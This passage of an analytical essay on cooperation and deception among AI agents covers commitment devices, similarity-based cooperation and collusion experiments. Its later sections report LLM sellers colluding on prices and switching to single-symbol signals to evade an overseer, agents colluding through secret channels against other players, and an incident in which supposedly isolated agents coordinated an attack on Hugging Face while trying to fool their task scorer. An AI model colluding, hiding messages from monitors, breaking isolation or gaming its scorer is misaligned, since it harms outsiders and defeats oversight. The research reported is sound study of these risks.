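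DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have these abilities. An agent would have to show that the code it displays is the code that controls it. Displaying the code may also reveal private facts that the agent meant to withhold until its partner qualified. And developers who work separately may build agents that can't recognise one another's commitments, an objection that *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also raises.

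One of their suggestions is a secure box where each agent puts a copy of itself. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. They report only what each agent has committed to do and disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. Attested hardware, a chip that signs a statement of which program it is running, could help prove that the displayed code is the real code. Both ideas establish what the program is, but if it is a neural network, its commitments may be hard to find among billions of numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could read each other's commitments unless their developers planned for it.

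Even perfect transparency could enable threats as well as cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews research on agents that can simulate each other. It notes that simulation helps when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

### Measured similarity

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, asked how little agents need to see of each other to cooperate. Their agents see only a single number that measures how differently the two make the present decision. This number might come from a mediator, or from evidence that both agents share a code base.

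The paper's main example uses the donation game's payoffs with 1 added to each. Each owner chooses a threshold for its agent. The agent then sees the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent, and helps if this total is no higher than its own threshold. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both agents always help, and each gets 2 on the donation game's scale.

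If one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, both agents see numbers that are 0.1 higher. The owner gains 0.2 because its agent helps only 80% of the time, but loses 0.3 because its partner helps only 90% of the time. If an owner wants its agent never to help, the best threshold is 0.5, at which the partner helps half the time and the owner averages 1.5. Exploiters lose here because an agent can't become less helpful without also becoming less similar to its partner.

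Agents don't easily find this arrangement by themselves. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* includes an experiment with neural networks in a more complicated dilemma, where each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. When two networks started at random and took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection. In 28 other runs, each network first learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

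The networks partly unlearned cooperation once they started adapting to each other. The researchers also point out a weakness in the first stage of training. A network that can tell copies from random opponents hasn't necessarily learned to tell cooperators from trained exploiters, which are the opponents it needs to recognise.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models similarity scores in a single prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, eight of the nine models defected nearly every time. Six of them never cooperated at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that its choice couldn't influence a separate player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%.

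Many of the models that cooperated seem to have treated the score as the chance that their partner would make the same choice as they did. In the donation game, an agent that reasons this way and assumes its partner will otherwise refuse expects 3*s* − 1 from helping and 0 from refusing, where *s* is the score, so it should help when *s* is above a third. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound even when the score is accurate, and it is certainly unsound when the score is meaningless.

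Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the similarity score came from. In two conditions, they said it measured how often the two agents had produced the same random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that the score was uninformative, though at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Kundu and colleagues warn that a similarity score can work as a "persuasive label". An exploiter that could attach such a label to itself would get several of these models to cooperate without resembling them.

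The models were also poor judges of similarity. On a test of very hard academic questions, different models gave such different answers that scores based on agreement led them to defect almost always. When a model instead judged similarity by reading its partner's answers and reasoning, it usually found the two of them very similar, and average payoffs reached 62% of the gain from full cooperation. This helped these models cooperate, but the researchers had not set them up to deceive each other. An exploiter could take advantage of a partner that judges similarity by reading explanations, since it only has to write in the right style.

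### Deposits

A deposit doesn't require anyone to understand how an agent works. Before a meeting, each agent that announces "I will cooperate" leaves an amount *F* with a third party. Liars forfeit it with probability *q*, and honest agents forfeit it by mistake with probability *r*. Honest agents then average 2 − *rF* and mimics 3 − *qF*, so mimics fall behind if

(*q* − *r*)*F* > 1.

The earlier condition on the cost of lying applies here too, but now the people who set up the market can choose that cost. The table assumes that the third party catches half the liars and wrongly punishes one honest agent in twenty.

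| Deposit | Honest agents earn | Mimics earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0 |

A deposit of 2 is slightly too small to make mimics fall behind, and 3 is enough, but only a deposit above 6 would stop them from lying.

Deposits suit software better than reputation does. An operator can abandon an agent that has a bad reputation and start a new copy, but doing so doesn't recover the deposit. Dafoe and colleagues call a penalty like losing a deposit a "soft" commitment device, because the agent can still break its word.

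With a deposit, the partner no longer has to recognise an honest agent, but the third party has to find out whether the agent helped. That is easy if the help was a payment and hard if it was advice. A general improvement in persuasion could also make deposits less effective. If mimics explain themselves so well that the third party catches only 30% of them, a deposit of 3 no longer works, because mimics average 2.1, more than the 1.85 that honest agents average.

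If the forfeited money goes to the partner, the partner has a reason to make false accusations. If such accusations raise *r* from 5% to 20% while *q* stays at 50%, the deposit has to exceed 3.3, and at that level honest agents lose about 0.67 per meeting to wrongful penalties.

### Mediators and contracts

A third party can also decide for the agents. Suppose each agent in the donation game can delegate its choice to a mediator with a published rule. If both agents delegate, the mediator helps on behalf of both. If only one does, the mediator refuses on its behalf. An agent that delegates gets 2 if its partner delegates too, and at worst 0. An agent that keeps its own choice and refuses never gets anything from a partner that delegates. A mimic can't fake cooperation by delegating, because an agent that delegates gives up the freedom to refuse.

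A contract leaves agents free to choose but changes their payoffs. If both agree that anyone who refuses to help pays the other 1.5, refusing a helpful partner yields 1.5 instead of 3, while helping one yields 2. This works like a deposit of 1.5 that agents forfeit if and only if they lie.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared these arrangements in four social dilemmas, using six versions of language models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the winning design took effect. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0% is what agents earn if everybody defects and 100% is what they earn if everybody cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

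| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with records that include partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| New partners, with their own records only | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection reduced cooperation when there was no arrangement and made it nearly universal under the arrangements that the researchers could test this way. GPT-4o, the oldest model, often failed to delegate even when it understood that delegating was best, and it became less common under selection. So in these games the arrangements made cooperation the more profitable strategy and did not depend on particular models being inclined to cooperate. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, cooperation reached about 72% with similarity scores based on tests of personality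 or moral reasoning, but that experiment used other models and only the prisoner's dilemma, so the comparison is rough.

Records of past behaviour did surprisingly little to support cooperation, though in theory they can sustain it as well as contracts can if they include enough about partners' earlier partners. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. Adding information about earlier partners didn't help and may have reduced cooperation, though the margins of error overlap. A good record helps cooperators only if other agents reward it, and these models mostly did not.

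Contracts had the highest average but also some of the most unequal results. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%, which is possible because contracts can transfer payoffs between agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent that can't gain by breaking its word may still gain by negotiating better terms, and skill with words helps with that too.

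The experiment also assumed perfect enforcement. The software carried out every mediator's rule and every payment exactly, and it always had correct information about what each agent had done. Outside such a game, someone has to find out what the agents did, sometimes by relying on accounts from very convincing agents.

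## Does the cooperators' gain come at others' expense?

The fourth disagreement is over how often a gain for cooperators is also a gain for society. Members of a price-fixing cartel, for example, are cooperators. Each gives up sales it could win by undercutting the others, and they do the same for it. A signal that helped them find and trust one another would have asymmetric benefit, because firms that keep the agreement would gain relative to firms that cheat on it, but their customers would lose.

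Suppose two shops sell an item that costs them 10 to supply. Of 100 customers, 60 would pay up to 16 for it and 40 would pay up to 12. If the shops compete, the price falls to about 10, everyone buys, and the customers gain 440 in total. If the shops agree to charge 16, only 60 customers buy, the shops make 180 each, and the customers gain nothing. The agreement transfers 360 from customers to shops and destroys another 80, because 40 people go without an item they valued at more than its cost.

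Either shop could nearly double its profit by charging slightly less than 16, so the agreement needs trust or enforcement. A deposit of 180 that a shop forfeits by undercutting would be enough. A shop that promises to keep its price up and then undercuts is an exploiter by the definition used so far, but its dishonesty protects customers from the higher price.

### The case for optimism

Dafoe and colleagues discuss this danger under the heading of exclusion and collusion. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another. Greater national unity in one country can endanger its rivals. Societies also forbid some cooperation because they depend on competition to reward effort and reveal information, which is why students may not share answers in an exam.

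They nevertheless propose, as a starting assumption, that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to be good for welfare on balance. Their first argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. If the gains are widespread, the direct benefits will plausibly outweigh this harm in many cases. The second is that gains in coercive skill cancel out. The third is historical. Cells formed larger organisms and tribes formed states, and these larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones.

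The first argument depends on what the new cooperation is for. If every trade in a town formed a cartel like the two shops', each household would gain as a seller and lose as a customer, and the town would lose a net 80 per cartel. Spreading the skill more widely would increase the loss. In the donation game, by contrast, each pair that learns to cooperate gains 4 and nobody else loses. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the argument depends on the social context and on the kind of competence that improves.

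The historical argument has a similar gap. Larger groups outlasted smaller ones, which shows that cooperation helped members of the larger groups, but not that it helped the people those groups conquered or displaced.

### Do gains in deception cancel out?

If receivers get better at catching lies as fast as exploiters get better at lying, the share of lies that succeed may stay the same. Dafoe and colleagues hope the two improvements will cancel out in this way. But that requires the exploiter and the receiver in a given encounter to have improved together, and agents will not all improve at the same time.

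Suppose mimics in the donation game deceive cooperators in half of their meetings. A new generation of models then becomes better at both lying and detecting lies. Cooperators that upgrade still fall for half the lies, but those that keep the old model fall for 90%. If cooperators always recognise one another, they earn about 2 while mimics are rare. Mimics earn more than cooperators once more than about 42% of cooperators still use the old model. Even below that level, agents with the old model lose nearly twice as much to mimics as upgraded ones. Their owners may be the people who can least afford new models.

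Equal improvement in lying and checking can also be wasteful. If each side gives up 0.2 of its payoff per meeting to lie or check better and the success rate doesn't change, everyone is 0.2 worse off. Receivers may also have to refuse more honest partners to keep mimics out. If they refuse 20% instead of 10%, honest agents' average payoff falls from 1.8 to 1.6, and no exploiter gains the difference.

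The cancelling argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth, but whether a lie only transfers wealth depends on the game. In the donation game, the mimic gains 3 from a believed lie and the victim loses 1, so the total rises, and most of the social damage comes from the mistrust that follows. In Aumann's stag hunt, the liar gains 1 and the victim loses 7, so the total falls by 6.

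For destructive skills, Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence, observing that leaders with nuclear weapons have become much less aggressive towards one another. But deterrence works only if victims can identify the culprit and respond, and a good lie may prevent both. Deterrence is weaker still against an operator that can discard the agent that lied and start another. So the cancelling argument gives some reason to expect that deception will not grow without limit, but doesn't show that the remaining harm is small.

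### Signals that outsiders miss

Even well-meaning cooperators may not want everyone to understand their signals. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) models signals that the intended audience understands and others miss. One example is the political "dog whistle", a phrase with a special meaning for some listeners and an ordinary one for the rest. Another is a joke that only people with certain background knowledge find funny.

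The population in the model has already dealt with free riders, so the remaining problem is to find suitable partners. Two people chosen at random have a probability *s* of being similar in norms and values, and similar people work together better. Each person can send two kinds of signal:

- An overt signal reaches a share *R* of the population and tells each receiver whether the sender is similar.
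- A covert signal reaches a smaller share *r* of similar people, and nobody else notices it.

Receivers like people they know to be similar and dislike people they know to be dissimilar. Without a signal, "generous" receivers stay neutral and "churlish" ones feel dislike.

People then work in pairs. Sometimes they choose their partners and are more likely to pair with someone they like. Each gets 1 if the partner is in fact similar and 0 otherwise. At other times they have to work with whoever is there, like students paired by a teacher. In these forced pairings each gets 1, minus a penalty *d* if the partner dislikes them and a further penalty if the dislike is mutual.

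Suppose 10 of the 100 people around a sender are similar to it, *R* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.2. If the sender signals overtly, 8 people learn that it is like them and 72 learn that it is not. If it signals covertly, only 2 of the similar people learn that it is like them, but nobody is offended. If all receivers are generous, a forced partner dislikes the overt sender 72% of the time and never dislikes the covert sender.

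If a share *α* of receivers are churlish, the chance that a forced partner dislikes the sender is *R*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *R*)*α* for an overt signal and *α*(1 − *rs*) for a covert one. The covert signal is therefore safer if

*α* < (1 − *s*) / (1 − *rs*/*R*).

In this example the limit is about 92%. Forced pairings also favour generous receivers, since disliking an unavoidable partner only makes the work harder. Free choice instead always favours overt signals, which sort people more accurately, and receivers who dislike strangers by default.

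Covert signals can take over when forced pairings are common, being disliked does real damage, and similar people are rare, especially if people can't easily avoid those they dislike. In one setting that gave forced and freely chosen pairings equal weight, covert signals took over when each partner's dislike reduced the odds of a freely chosen pairing by 10%, and overt signals took over when it reduced them by 40%.

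Covert signals must also be fairly unreliable. If nearly all similar people noticed them, a receiver who noticed no signal from someone would have good evidence that the person was different, and more reason to treat them that way.

Smaldino and colleagues conclude that covert signals can aid cooperation, because they let people find some of their best partners without spoiling relations with everyone else. Dissimilar people can gain too, because when they are forced to pair up, both do worse if they dislike each other. A hidden signal therefore doesn't have to work against those who miss it.

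But the model gives payoffs only to the two people working together, so it can't represent a plot that harms anyone else. It also contains no exploiters, so it can't show whether covert signals would keep mimics out. For the two shops, a signal that customers and regulators miss would be more useful than a deposit, because a deposit requires a third party willing to hold money for a cartel.

### Sellers that can talk

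Several experiments have let language-model agents send each other messages in a market. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots. Each lot cost sellers 80 and was worth 100 to buyers, so the competitive price was 90. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could offer to trade one lot. In half of the 20 sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to fix prices.

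Sellers planned together more when they could talk, according to a model that rated their private reasoning. They also asked for higher and increasingly similar prices. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that communication increased collusion. They then tested two variations of the sessions with messages. In one, an overseer read the messages and could punish collusion. In the other, a message from the chief executive threatened sellers with decommissioning if they didn't keep their margins up.

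| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

The effect of messages on the price actually paid is uncertain. Prices with and without messages differ by 2.81, the margins of error overlap, and the price with messages is barely above the competitive price. Sellers' profit was lower with messages, though the margins of error overlap there too. Dividing sellers' profit by their profit on each lot suggests roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without. Each missed trade loses a gain of 20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared, so the attempt to collude probably hurt both sides.

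Pressure from the chief executive raised prices much more clearly than the channel did, and the overseer could not undo this effect. When the overseer detected strong collusion, it limited sellers to five characters per message. Some continued with single symbols such as "~" and "↓", which Agrawal and colleagues read as proposals to hold or lower prices. The limit pushed these sellers towards signals that outsiders would find harder to interpret.

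Agents can talk about working together without forming a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) describes a trading experiment in which two agents had private knowledge of an asset's value and could exchange messages of up to 30 words over 200 periods. Large orders move the price against both traders, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do.

When agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B could see each other's orders, 84% of their relevant messages proposed acting together. But 54% proposed trading more, and only 10% proposed trading less. On a scale where 0 is competitive trading and 1 is a cartel, the agents scored −6.5, which means they traded far more aggressively than competitors would. None of the messages examined threatened to punish a partner for trading too much. A regulator searching for words like "coordinate" would have found many matches even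 though the agents had not formed a cartel.

Agents can also raise prices without exchanging messages, so blocking messages would not prevent this kind of harm. Tran and Yu ran a pricing game between two GPT-5.2 agents with no message channel. In two of eight sessions, the agents settled on cartel-like prices and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. To test whether anything enforced those prices, Tran and Yu copied the market, forced one agent to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. The rival matched the cut in full. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) likewise reports that tacit collusion, which involves no agreement, raised prices by 57% with GPT-5-mini and 22% with DeepSeek-R1.

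When agents collude through a hidden channel, others can lose. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) compared colluding and independent bidders in simulated auctions and found that collusion reduced revenue by roughly 11 to 12 credits for three of four models and hardly at all for the fourth. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 31 plays of a bluffing game in which two players had adopted a secret channel. In every one, the pair used the channel to coordinate against the other players. They often described their bond as unbreakable, and this trust was part of what made them dangerous to the others.

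### The Hugging Face incident

Agents have also cooperated against outsiders beyond simulated games. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

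METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Those agents were cooperators by the definition used here, and communication made them more harmful to a company outside the group. This is the strongest evidence so far for the worry about exclusion, although a single incident can't show how often such cooperation does more harm than good.

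It is much weaker evidence about honesty. Many of the agents shared the goal of fooling the program that scored their tasks, so they had little reason to mislead one another about how to do it. The number of messages doesn't show how many were true, or whether honest senders did better than dishonest ones.
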